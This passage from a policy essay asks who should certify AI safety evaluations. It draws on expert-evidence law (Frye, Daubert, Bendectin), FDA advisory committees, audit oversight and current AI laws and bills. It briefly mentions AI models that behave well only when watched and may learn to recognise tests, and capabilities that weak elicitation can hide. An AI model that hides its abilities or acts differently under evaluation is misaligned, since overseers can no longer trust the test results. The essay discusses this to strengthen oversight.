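The hardest problem is that consensus forms around general facts, while a certifier has to judge one particular test run. No learned society will issue a statement on whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit hacking from its latest model in March. Cheng sees the same difficulty with facts about individual plaintiffs and suggests two ways around it. One is to find out which method the community accepts and then trust the expert who applied it. That would be risky here, because weak elicitation is a fault in how a test is applied, and the expert may work for the developer. The other is to ask what the community would conclude if it looked at the case. A certifier could give outside evaluators the full record of the run, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and ask whether their colleagues would regard it as a serious effort. She would still be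 deferring to the community, but this would take far more work than looking up a consensus statement, and the developer would have to open its records.

Even then the evaluators can answer only part of her question. They may be able to say how often tests of this kind miss a dangerous capability. But whether one miss in twenty is acceptable in a model with millions of users isn't a question about evaluation methods, and on Cheng's own account she doesn't have to defer to them on it.

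## The case for a generalist applying listed criteria

Someone outside the field can decide how many misses a certifier should tolerate. In Daubert, seven justices gave judges a much larger question, whether the method works at all. David Faigman (2013), in *The Daubert Revolution and the Birth of Modernity*, called himself "a fan" of that ruling, and he remains one of its main academic defenders. A Schachtman Law post on the article quotes him as saying that the Daubert factors are only guidelines and that the judge must find the method valid enough to support the testimony.

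Christopher Mueller argued in *Daubert Asks the Right Questions* (2003) that Daubert "asks directly the question that Frye put only indirectly". On this view, general acceptance matters only because experts tend to accept methods that work, so a judge who can find out whether a method works does not need to know whether experts accept it.

### Refusing a field's word for itself

When the Bendectin case came back from the U.S. Supreme Court, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the appeals court that something "doesn't become 'scientific knowledge' just because it's uttered by a scientist". The experts' assurances were not enough, and the side offering an expert had to produce some objective, independent evidence that the method was sound.

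The same reasoning applies when a whole field vouches for a technique. If a thousand practitioners all earn their living from it, their assurances should count as one, because they share the same interest. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) gives the example of firearms examiners, who routinely tell juries that a cartridge case came from one gun to the practical exclusion of every other gun in the world. Research doesn't support such a categorical claim, but a judge who asked only what firearms examiners accept might never find that out.

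(Bendectin itself is a poor test of this argument, because scientific opinion and the judges' criteria pointed the same way. Kozinski could not find a single scientist outside the litigation who blamed the drug for limb defects.)

The opposite mistake is to reject a good method because it is too new to have adherents. The justices thought that an absolute requirement of general acceptance clashed with the "liberal thrust" of the 1975 rules, and Kozinski took them to allow a method that only a minority of scientists accept, as long as the expert can explain it and show that he followed it. Rejecting new methods matters more for AI than it did for birth defects, because an evaluator who devises a better way to catch models that behave well only when watched may need a year to win over her colleagues, and by then developers may have replaced the models she built it for. A certifier with written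 criteria could review her evidence within a month.

Written criteria also require the party offering evidence to justify it. Dr Palmer, an expert for the families suing over the drug Bendectin, was ready to testify that it had caused each child's birth defects. He had examined the medical records, which apparently showed when the mothers took the drug, and he believed that it caused defects in general. But most birth defects have no known cause, and Palmer offered no testable theory of how he had ruled out other causes. A judge who knows to ask how his conclusion could be tested can expose this gap without learning embryology. Similarly, an AI developer who knows that the official will ask how often a test misses a dangerous model has a reason to find out before applying.

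Listed criteria work only if someone insists that the generalist answer them. Faigman says the *Daubert* factors quickly became a "talisman" for the lower courts, which recited them but rarely applied them in substance. Bernstein, in *The Misbegotten Judicial Resistance to the Daubert Revolution*, complains that some federal judges ignore the wording of Rule 702 and follow older, laxer precedents.

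### Reasons, appeals and opponents

Before Daubert, a judge could tell an expert that his fellow experts, not the court, had rejected his work. Now, Mueller says, the judge has "less room to hide" because he has to say for himself whether the testimony is well grounded. Faigman and his co-authors prefer judges to juries partly because a judge makes a public ruling that a higher court can review, while a jury gives a verdict without explaining its view of the science.

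Federal judges serve for life, so they answer to the public mainly through the reasons they give for their rulings. An official also answers to an elected government. A panel of evaluators may answer to nobody outside the field unless the law makes it publish its reasoning.

Joiner weakened the argument from appeal by telling appeals courts to review trial judges' rulings on expert evidence leniently, as even supporters of Daubert say. Faigman points out that a weedkiller's risk of causing cancer is the same in Brooklyn as in Manhattan. He thinks a trial judge deserves deference on whether a witness seemed shaken, but an appeals court can read the toxicology just as well. Mueller also wants appeals courts to give up the lenient standard. In 2013 Faigman went further and inferred from that standard that the justices had mainly wanted to help trial judges control their caseloads and had put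 scientific validity second.

Faigman's distinction between general and case-specific questions also applies to AI. Whether a model's failure on a set of hacking tasks can ever show that it is harmless to hospitals is a general question, and one appealable ruling could settle it for every developer. Whether one company tried hard enough in March to get its model to complete those tasks is a case-specific question. Faigman would let a jury decide how well an expert applied a sound method, which fits poorly with the amended Rule 702. A certifier has no jury, so it has to answer both kinds of question.

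Mueller gives another reason for a separate gatekeeper. He expects a person to judge the science better, whatever their training, if they don't also have to decide which side should win. In an AI company, the executive who judges whether the tests are good enough may also want to release the model.

The gatekeeper doesn't have to spot every flaw, because in a lawsuit the other side is looking for them. Kozinski expected the opposing party to present evidence that a method was unsound, after which the trial judge would hold a hearing. He argued for peer review by citing another Bendectin lawsuit, in New Jersey, where it might have caught glaring arithmetical errors by the plaintiffs' experts. The case also shows that litigation can expose such errors.

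Faigman nevertheless thinks that the adversarial process suits scientific disagreements badly, and one reason is how lawyers find their experts. *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?* reports a survey of eminent American scientists and engineers. Of the 366 who answered in full, more than half had received a request for expert advice from a lawyer, party or judge, and over 90% of those had agreed at least once. So good experts are available. But among the 135 who gave reasons for refusing a request, 24% said that the evidence had not favoured the side that asked. The lawyer can then look for somebody friendlier, and no rule makes her reveal whom she consulted first. (Only 11% of those invited filled in the full survey, so the exact percentages are shaky.)

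A developer could hire several evaluators and submit only the favorable reports. One criterion is therefore whether the developer has listed everyone it hired to test the model, including those whose reports it left out. Since a certifier may hear only from the developer, somebody would also have to pay for an opponent to challenge the developer's case.

### Factors and forms

The justices declined to set out a "definitive checklist or test", and Kozinski did not treat their criteria as one. He decided that testability and error rate were of little use for judging experts who had mostly reread other people's studies. When experts had done their research for the lawsuit, he looked for peer review or, failing that, a treatise, journal article or professional association's statement showing that at least a recognised minority of scientists used the same methods.

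Most of these criteria still depend on scientists' opinions, since editors have to accept an article and an association has to issue a statement. Kozinski required less agreement among scientists than the Frye standard did, but he still relied on their judgment. He also said that courts should not penalize fingerprint and voice analysts for developing their expertise mainly for litigation, because the courtroom is where they work. That is fair to the analysts, but it also excuses fields that have few customers outside the courts to notice their mistakes.

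A person using a form checks whether each required item is present, so if the form requires publication, an unpublished method fails. A judge who treats publication as a factor to weigh can ask why the method is unpublished, and can accept that the work was finished last month but not that no journal would take it.

A form would also not easily catch a valid method applied to the wrong question. The U.S. Supreme Court justices called the requirement that evidence bear on the question at issue "fit". For example, astronomers can establish that the moon was full on a particular night. That helps show whether the night was dark, but not whether somebody was unusually likely to behave irrationally, unless someone first shows a link between the two. An assessor would tick a box marked "valid method" in both cases.

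Flexible factors make decisions less predictable. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, noted that the evidence rules give trial judges a great deal of discretion, and that one court may treat a problem under Rule 702 while a court in a neighbouring circuit treats it under Rule 703. People who regulate products often prefer fixed requirements for this reason. American law requires regulators to state car safety standards in objective terms. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and similar devices because the government had described the crash-test dummy so loosely that the same car might pass in one laboratory and fail in another. When the dummy, the speed and the permitted forces are all in writing, a manufacturer can run the test before selling any cars, and new companies must meet the same requirements as established ones.

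Lists can also take little work to apply. For many non-prescription medicines, such as antacids, the US drug regulator publishes the permitted ingredients, doses and label wording. A company that keeps to them can sell its product without applying for individual approval.

But a dangerous product can meet listed criteria on paper. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV staff visited eight times over ten years, always with notice, and did not test the implants.

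Lists also go out of date. In 1912, British rules required more lifeboats for larger ships, but the requirement stopped increasing at 10,000 tons. The Titanic, at over 46,000 tons, carried more lifeboats than the rules required, but they had room for only about half of the people on board.

The people being tested can also read the listed criteria. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on for it. On the road, some of those diesel cars emitted up to forty times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

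If a rule required developers to make at least ten attempts at each hacking task, an official could check compliance in a minute, and every developer would be treated alike. But most developers would make exactly ten attempts, and the rule would become obsolete once somebody found that models tend to succeed on the hundredth. It seems better to specify what the developer must hand over, such as every prompt, tool and attempt, and let the official decide whether it is enough.

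### "Amateur scientists"

Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that judges had some gatekeeping to do, but he objected to how much science the majority seemed to want from them. Kozinski, who had to apply the factors, called himself and his colleagues "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". He also saw that the factors left the hardest questions open, such as what error rate is acceptable, by what standard, and what follows if only the party's own expert has tested the method.

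Faigman calls judges "profoundly unqualified" to decide the empirical questions they have taken on, and notes that science, technology, engineering and maths majors made up only 6.6% of American law school applicants in 2023. He still thinks judges should decide many of those questions.

Defenders of generalist judgment usually argue that judging a method is easier than practising it. In *Juries Judging Science*, Valerie Hans (2025) argues that judges and jurors need only enough understanding to apply the evidence to the case. She cites a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry mystified the jurors but nearly all of them reached sensible views about the verdict. The example is weaker than it looks, because a jury can decide a trade secrets dispute fairly without deciding whether the chemistry is right, while a gatekeeper has to decide whether the method is sound. A better argument is that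 the same few mistakes turn up in every field. *Evaluating Scientific Evidence* tries to equip judges on this basis, with probabilistic reasoning and hypothesis testing as common themes.

Kozinski's own opinion is a fair test of the reply. California law required the families to show that Bendectin had more probably than not caused the children's defects. Limb defects of this kind occur in about one birth in a thousand anyway. Suppose that the rate among mothers who took a drug were 1.5 per thousand. Of every three affected children, two would have had the defect without the drug, so for any one child the drug is probably not to blame. If a drug multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of cases it accounts for is

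(*R* − 1) / *R*

which exceeds a half only when *R* is above 2.

None of the families' epidemiologists claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Apart from Palmer, the experts would say only that the drug was "capable of causing" birth defects. The court needed some arithmetic and careful reading to see this, and it settled the case. Kozinski admitted that requiring a doubling would leave some injured children without compensation, and that a smaller increase might still count when combined with other evidence. Cheng complains that some judges have treated the doubling as an entry requirement rather than as one factor to weigh.

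Kozinski never had to decide whether the epidemiologists had good reasons for using only some of the available data. He said that they might have rescued their method by explaining the choice, and that he would have been inclined to let them try if the families had not lost on the other point. An epidemiologist might have seen quickly whether the choice was defensible or dishonest, but a judge would probably have had to ask one. So the reply holds for checking whether experts have shown their work and whether they claim more than it supports, but not for judging choices within the method that only practitioners learn to make.

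Faigman now wants courts to commission independent peer reviews of expert reports. He co-founded a company, JuriLytics, to supply them, and a Mississippi trial court used it to review both sides' experts in a dispute involving auditing standards. But many lawyers wanted reviews that supported their side, and several judges told him they were reluctant to hire a for-profit firm. The company closed in 2020.

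### An official with published criteria

Suppose the forty-task hacking test goes to an official with published criteria, or to a court, as some bills propose. The official or judge would start by asking whether anybody had run the test on a model already known to be good at hacking, and how often it missed that ability, rather than what evaluators think of it. She would also ask whether the testers had written down their procedure and followed it, and whether failing these tasks bears on the claim the developer wants to make. She could reject the test if nobody had tried it on a capable model, even if every laboratory used it, and accept one that few evaluators had heard of if its error rates were good.

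A developer could appeal against a refusal and dispute the generalist's published reasons. Nobody has the same incentive to appeal against an approval, and a wrong approval is the more dangerous mistake, so the law would have to give outsiders the right to challenge approvals.

Elicitation would give the generalist the most trouble. She can count the attempts, but she can't tell whether a professional would think the prompts were any good. She can, however, give an outside team the same access and two weeks to try the same tasks. If the developer reported no successes in forty tasks and the outsiders get nine, she can conclude that the developer's effort fell short without judging the prompts herself. If the outsiders also get none, she has learned less, because they may have been no better at elicitation. To find out how good they were, she would have to ask other evaluators.

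## The case for dividing the decision

Whether an official applies written criteria or defers to evaluators, she will need evaluators to answer some questions and will have to answer others herself. A mixed arrangement divides the work deliberately, with experts explaining what a test can show and a generalist who answers to the public deciding whether that is enough.

Experts and generalists can also catch each other's mistakes. The generalist may notice that all the experts work for one company, or that they have answered an easier question than the one she asked. If she ignores their advice, they can say so in public. How well this works depends mainly on who sets the standard, who applies it, who can overrule whom and who pays. Courts, drug regulators and accountants have answered these questions differently, and the proposals for AI borrow from all of them.

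### A judge who looks for consensus

In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans keep Cheng's idea of deferring to the expert community, but they don't trust jurors to find out what those experts think. A juror may hear experts once in a lifetime, but a judge hears them for years, from many fields, and should get better at telling who is describing a field honestly.

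Under their plan, the judge would hold a hearing before the trial, where witnesses would report what experts in the field believe. A witness could even be a sociologist who has studied the field up close. The judge would consider seven factors. Some concern the witness, such as whether he knows the community, has identified the right one and has measured agreement by a recognised method. One such method maps which papers cite which. If the literature splits into groups of papers that mostly cite one another, the field has probably not reached agreement. Other factors concern the agreement itself, such as whether money or politics produced it, or whether somebody is deliberately keeping a settled dispute alive.

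The hearing could end in three ways:

- **The field strongly agrees.** The judge tells the jury to treat the fact as established, and neither side may call witnesses against it. The parties can still argue that somebody applied the method badly, for example by contaminating a DNA sample.
- **Two communities disagree.** Fingerprint examiners consider their identifications reliable, while academic critics agree that nobody has established this. The judge describes both positions, and each side may call experts from either community.
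- **Nobody agrees.** The judge falls back on Daubert.

The main evidence that judges can tell what a field believes comes from Finland, where the sociologist Jaakko Taipale studied eleven Helsinki verdicts on brain injuries. The judges could not assess the medicine, so they relied on what the experts said about one another and about their field. Taipale described how the judges chose but did not show that they chose correctly, and he warned that the dominant view in a courtroom may not match medical opinion outside it. The Helsinki judges also heard the same experts on the same subject repeatedly, which American federal judges rarely do. An AI certifier would be more like the Helsinki judges, because she would see the same kinds of test, and often the same evaluators, every few months.

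Caudill, Collins and Evans are too confident that a judge would recognise a manufactured controversy. One of their examples is shaken baby syndrome, which they say most paediatric specialists accept and a few outliers dispute. In November 2025 New Jersey's highest court excluded testimony about the syndrome in two cases because the prosecution had not shown that biomechanical engineers accepted the theory. A judge who looked only at paediatricians would have found a strong consensus and barred the defence from calling the engineers.

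### Scientists appointed by the court

A judge can also appoint her own experts. Under Rule 706 of the federal evidence rules, each side may question a court-appointed expert before and during the trial, and may still call its own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the court-appointed expert, in proportions the judge sets.

Judges seldom appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal judges to find out why. Sidak (2013), who had just served as Judge Posner's appointed expert on damages, still described the practice as "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. Scientists' reluctance is only part of the reason. In the survey of eminent scientists reported in *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?*, 84% agreed that scientists should normally help when courts ask. Among those who had turned down a request, 66%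 cited timing or other commitments.

The best-documented panel is Judge Pointer's, whose four members all sided with the makers of silicone breast implants. Hooper, Cecil and Willging followed it for two years for *Neutral Science Panels* (2001). More than 27,000 lawsuits had reached Pointer's court, many claiming that leaking silicone caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1994 he had refused a manufacturer's request for a panel because it would cost too much and the science was changing too fast. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began looking for experts of their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Pointer for a national panel instead, a request one of them called an act of desperation, and this time the manufacturers objected.

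Pointer chose the scientists with the help of a six-member panel made up of a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three doctors. The panel looked for active researchers, preferably full professors, who had never studied implants or taken a public position on them. About half of its work was checking for conflicts of interest, and its members sold their own shares in the twenty or so companies involved. It nominated an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist.

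Pointer asked the four whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer. They reported in November 1998, about two years after he appointed them. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any connective tissue disease. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal data showed no effect on autoimmune disease, and the rheumatologist noted that many of the women's complaints were common in the general population. Later independent scientific reviews reached conclusions consistent with theirs.

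Lawyers then questioned the four panel members on video for eight days, so that courts across the country could use the tapes. The tapes were supposed to be the panel's main product, but technicians were still editing them in March 2001, by which time most of the cases had settled. The written report had more effect. Claims for disease throughout the body dropped out of the negotiations, and settlements shrank. One defence lawyer said the report gave "nonscientist judges the courage and confidence to rule". In another case, a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, then overturned its $10 million award for lack of scientific evidence.

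Judge Robert Jones in Oregon, who had about 70 of the cases, wanted advisers rather than witnesses. His first cousin, a prominent biochemist, found four for him, and they reported in about four months. Three saw little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned as their field does. Jones still excluded those epidemiologists' testimony, partly because none of the 16 studies they relied on showed an increase in risk large enough to prove causation under Oregon law. Some plaintiffs' lawyers complained that he had overridden the one adviser who favoured them, but that adviser had answered a question about epidemiology, and the judge had to decide how much proof Oregon law requires.

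Neutral experts were hard to find. A well-known Oregon rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists were ruled out because they had endorsed the article. Public agreement within a field therefore reduces the number of its members who can serve on a neutral panel. In AI, a certifier who wants evaluators with no stated view on a popular test may have to use people who have never worked with it.

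### An agency and its advisory committee

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public and vote on it. The agency's leaders also get advice from their own scientists, and they don't have to follow the committee's vote. The IBM Center for The Business of Government argues that this kind of public, independent advice makes people trust the agency's decisions more.

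The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covers 376 meetings with votes on drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015 and puts the rate of disagreement at 22%. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs alone from 2010 to 2021 and reports that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event* reports that the agency approved a product against a negative vote only six times between 2017 and 2022.

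These figures don't show how much influence the committees have, because the FDA's own scientists might have reached the same answer without them. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55% of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and one of its advisory committees concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA asked the committee whether the trials showed that the drug helped patients, and ten of the eleven members voted against approval, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings*. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a faster route because it cleared a protein from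 the brain, a ground on which the committee had not voted. Several committee members resigned.

### Private auditors under a public overseer

Investors can't inspect a company's books, so American law requires public companies to hire an accounting firm to check them. The firm depends on its client for the fee. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt.

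In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the board's standards and can overturn its penalties. Clients still pay their auditors, but auditors now also risk punishment by the board.

In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and most of these failures did not mean that the accounts were wrong. The findings still show that professional auditors often do too little work even when they know they may be inspected, and that these failures would have gone unnoticed without inspections.

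### The versions proposed for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Private auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as training records and the inside of the model. They would check the company's safety claims, choosing their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and publish a summary. They would also look at the whole organisation, since a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

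The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more confidential access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Every audit available now therefore depends to some degree on the company's honesty, and any certificate should include that caveat.

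An accreditation scheme would license auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would hold them to account. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. The proposal also calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers and would be natural candidates for accreditation. This is a reason to want the government's approval of the standards to be more than a formality, though not a reason to dismiss the idea.

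A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, an idea that comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the hacking test, the claim might be that the model would be little help to an attacker. The evidence would be the model's failure at forty tasks, and the argument would be that a real attack is harder than any of them. Writing the argument down lets a generalist ask a security expert about that one step without having to follow everything else.

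In this scheme the developer builds the case, a government body or accredited third party checks it, and a registry keeps it for later oversight. Lee and colleagues explain why the method fits AI badly. Engineers know what they designed an aircraft to do, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. A business may also build its product on another company's model, and that model can change without notice after the review.

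Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a "Validity Case" for systems that make claims about people. Suppose an employer uses software to predict which applicants would stay for a year, and managers read a low score as a sign of laziness. The employer would have to justify that reading, and accurate predictions would not be enough, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions. An assessor would then make one of four findings. Applied to AI safety claims, they would work like this:

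| Finding | Consequence | Example from the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Rewrite or withdraw it | "The model is safe" |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the claim or don't rely on it | "The model cannot hack a hospital" |
| The evidence supports a limited claim | Rely on that claim only | "The model is no better at these tasks than last year's" |
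| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend reliance and review earlier decisions | An outside team succeeds at nine tasks that the developer reported as failures |

Mukundan and colleagues also show that when two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. A model may fail forty tasks because it can't hack, or because the testers didn't draw the ability out. By Bayes' rule, the odds between these explanations after the test are

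odds before the test × P(forty failures | it cannot hack) / P(forty failures | it can, but the testers did not draw it out)

If both probabilities are close to 1, the odds hardly change, and forty more tasks with the same prompts won't help. A generalist can understand this and ask for a different kind of evidence, such as an attempt by a team with better tools. Nobody has yet tested whether assessors using the Validity Case would reach consistent findings. Mukundan and colleagues also warn that a completed template "alone provides no assurance".

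### How the designs differ

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | Who can overrule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus hearing | The expert community, as the judge understands it | The judge, who instructs the jury | An appeals court | The parties, for their witnesses |
| National implant panel | The law; the judge wrote the questions | Four scientists, then each trial court | Trial judges and juries | The courts and the parties |
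| FDA committee | Congress; the agency writes the questions | The committee votes and the agency decides | Agency leaders overrule the committee; courts overrule the agency | Taxpayers and drug companies |
| Financial audit | The PCAOB, with government approval | A private audit firm | The PCAOB, then the Securities and Exchange Commission | The audited company; a levy on companies and brokers funds the PCAOB |
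| Frontier AI audit | The auditor of auditors, with government approval | Accredited private auditors | The auditor of auditors, by withdrawing accreditation | Undecided |
| Safety case | A regulator or standards body | The developer argues and a reviewer checks | The reviewer, by refusing approval | Usually the developer |
| Validity Case | The law, with an assessor setting the evidence needed for each claim | The assessor | A reviewer who can correct decisions, and whoever can suspend use | The institution for its evidence; undecided for the assessor |

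### Nobody responsible

When many people are involved, each may assume that another has done the checking. In September 2006 a British Nimrod, a military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it, and another company, QinetiQ, had served as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

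Judge Pointer's panel had a milder version of the same problem. One member, who chaired a medical school, asked a manufacturer to help fund a conference on an unrelated subject. The conflict-of-interest form required members to report such changes to the selection panel, which no longer existed. The plaintiffs tried to have the member removed, but Pointer refused because the instructions had been unclear.

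The defence of mixed arrangements is that these failures came from vague duties. When the FDA approved Aduhelm, it was clear that the agency's leaders had made the decision, because ten experts had publicly voted the other way. For AI, one official should sign the certificate and explain any departure from the experts' advice, and the experts should have to publish what they examined. If QinetiQ had been required to list the reports it had read, the gap in its review would have been obvious.

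### Whoever writes the question

An official can also get the answer she wants by choosing what to ask. The FDA got around the Aduhelm vote by approving the drug on grounds it had not put to the committee. A certifier could ask evaluators whether a developer followed standard procedure without asking whether that procedure would catch a dangerous model.

The burden of proof also matters. Pointer asked whether research supported the conclusion that implants caused disease, because the plaintiffs had to prove that they did. A safety regulator might ask whether research showed that implants did *not* cause disease, and weak studies would then count against the manufacturer. So a certifier who relies on a panel's answer has to check whether the panel was asked for evidence of harm or evidence of safety.

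Judges have found some ways to limit the power that comes with choosing the experts' questions. Jones invited both sides to propose questions for his advisers, and Pointer consulted the parties on his instructions. Pointer's second question, whether reasonable scientists might disagree, made it harder for the panel to hide doubt. A certifier could publish her questions in advance and let the experts add any they think she missed. She would keep the final decision, but anyone could see which questions she had left out.

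### Time and money

Hooper and colleagues recommend expert panels only for extraordinary cases. Pointer's panel took three years and cost about $940,000, plus more than $1.1 million for lawyers to represent the scientists. That is less than $80 for each of the 27,000 lawsuits. Jones's advisers cost only $76,000, but for about 70 lawsuits that is more than $1,000 each. Pointer's panel cost less per lawsuit because it answered a question that thousands of cases shared.

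This suggests using panels for what Faigman would class as general questions, which many developers share, and leaving each developer's test run to a small team. Most of Pointer's scientists thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines, and one suggested keeping a list of experts screened in advance. But Jones's advisers, who had four months, complained that they had too little time to read the research.

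Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption stops being true. That protects users only if someone has the power to withdraw the certificate when a finding lapses, and an auditor paid by the developer is poorly suited to do that.

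## Who decides under current AI laws and bills

Lawmakers have begun to specify who judges AI safety evaluations, usually without mentioning Frye or Daubert. Several new provisions direct developers to follow accepted practice, which sounds much like Frye's general acceptance test. The provisions differ in who checks compliance, and some don't have anyone check it.

### Accepted practice in European law

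The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet a list of requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Article 8 requires developers to meet them taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but like Frye, it does not specify whose acknowledgement counts. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for defining this in "harmonised standards". Once the European Commission has published the reference to such a standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. National standards bodies nominate the drafters, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result.

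Under the EU AI Act, specialists turn their field's view into listed criteria, and for most high-risk uses the developer applies them to its own system. Only a few kinds of system, including some that identify people by their faces, may need an outside certifier. National authorities can later order a company to fix or withdraw a product. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards that set out the criteria weren't ready.

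The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with the most capable models must evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

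The code distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art", which the other laws treat as one idea. Its glossary defines best practice as roughly the methods that the companies making these models accept as best, and state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A hacking test that every developer uses could therefore still fall short of the state of the art. The code also sets criteria for elicitation, which must be strong enough to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Companies must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is very similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

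The European Commission's AI Office judges whether a company has done enough. It can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects. If the panel suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert. The Commission may then evaluate the model itself, appoint panel members to do so, or ultimately order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission doesn't have to do any of this, and the EU's courts can review what it does. Like an FDA advisory committee, the panel gives non-binding advice, but it can also raise questions that officials haven't asked.

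### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks and how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state's attorney general can sue a company that publishes no framework, doesn't follow its own, or makes false statements about the risks.

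No official decides whether the tests are good enough, so a company could comply by writing that it gives its model forty hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and then doing that.

When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. That was a reasonable argument for a first law, since companies could clearly meet the duties. It also shows that a consensus standard demands little when only a handful of companies do the work, because the companies under the law also set the consensus. Faigman made the same complaint about firearms examiners.

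New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a court enforcing the ban would have had to examine the developer's evidence closely. Amendments removed the ban. The Act now closely follows California's law, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

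Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws. The main difference, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, is that it requires developers to get independent third-party audits. An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to lie, but the other benefits depend on what the auditor has to check. The auditor might check whether the company did what its framework promised, or whether the framework promised enough. The company with forty tasks and one attempt at each would pass the first kind of audit.

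### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would have checked both whether companies followed their frameworks and whether their safeguards were adequate. Oversight would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already worked with the main developers on a voluntary basis. The audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

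In exchange, the draft included a broad override of state law, known as preemption, that covered the states' own standards for evaluating models. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, thought the draft was the best federal scheme anyone had proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

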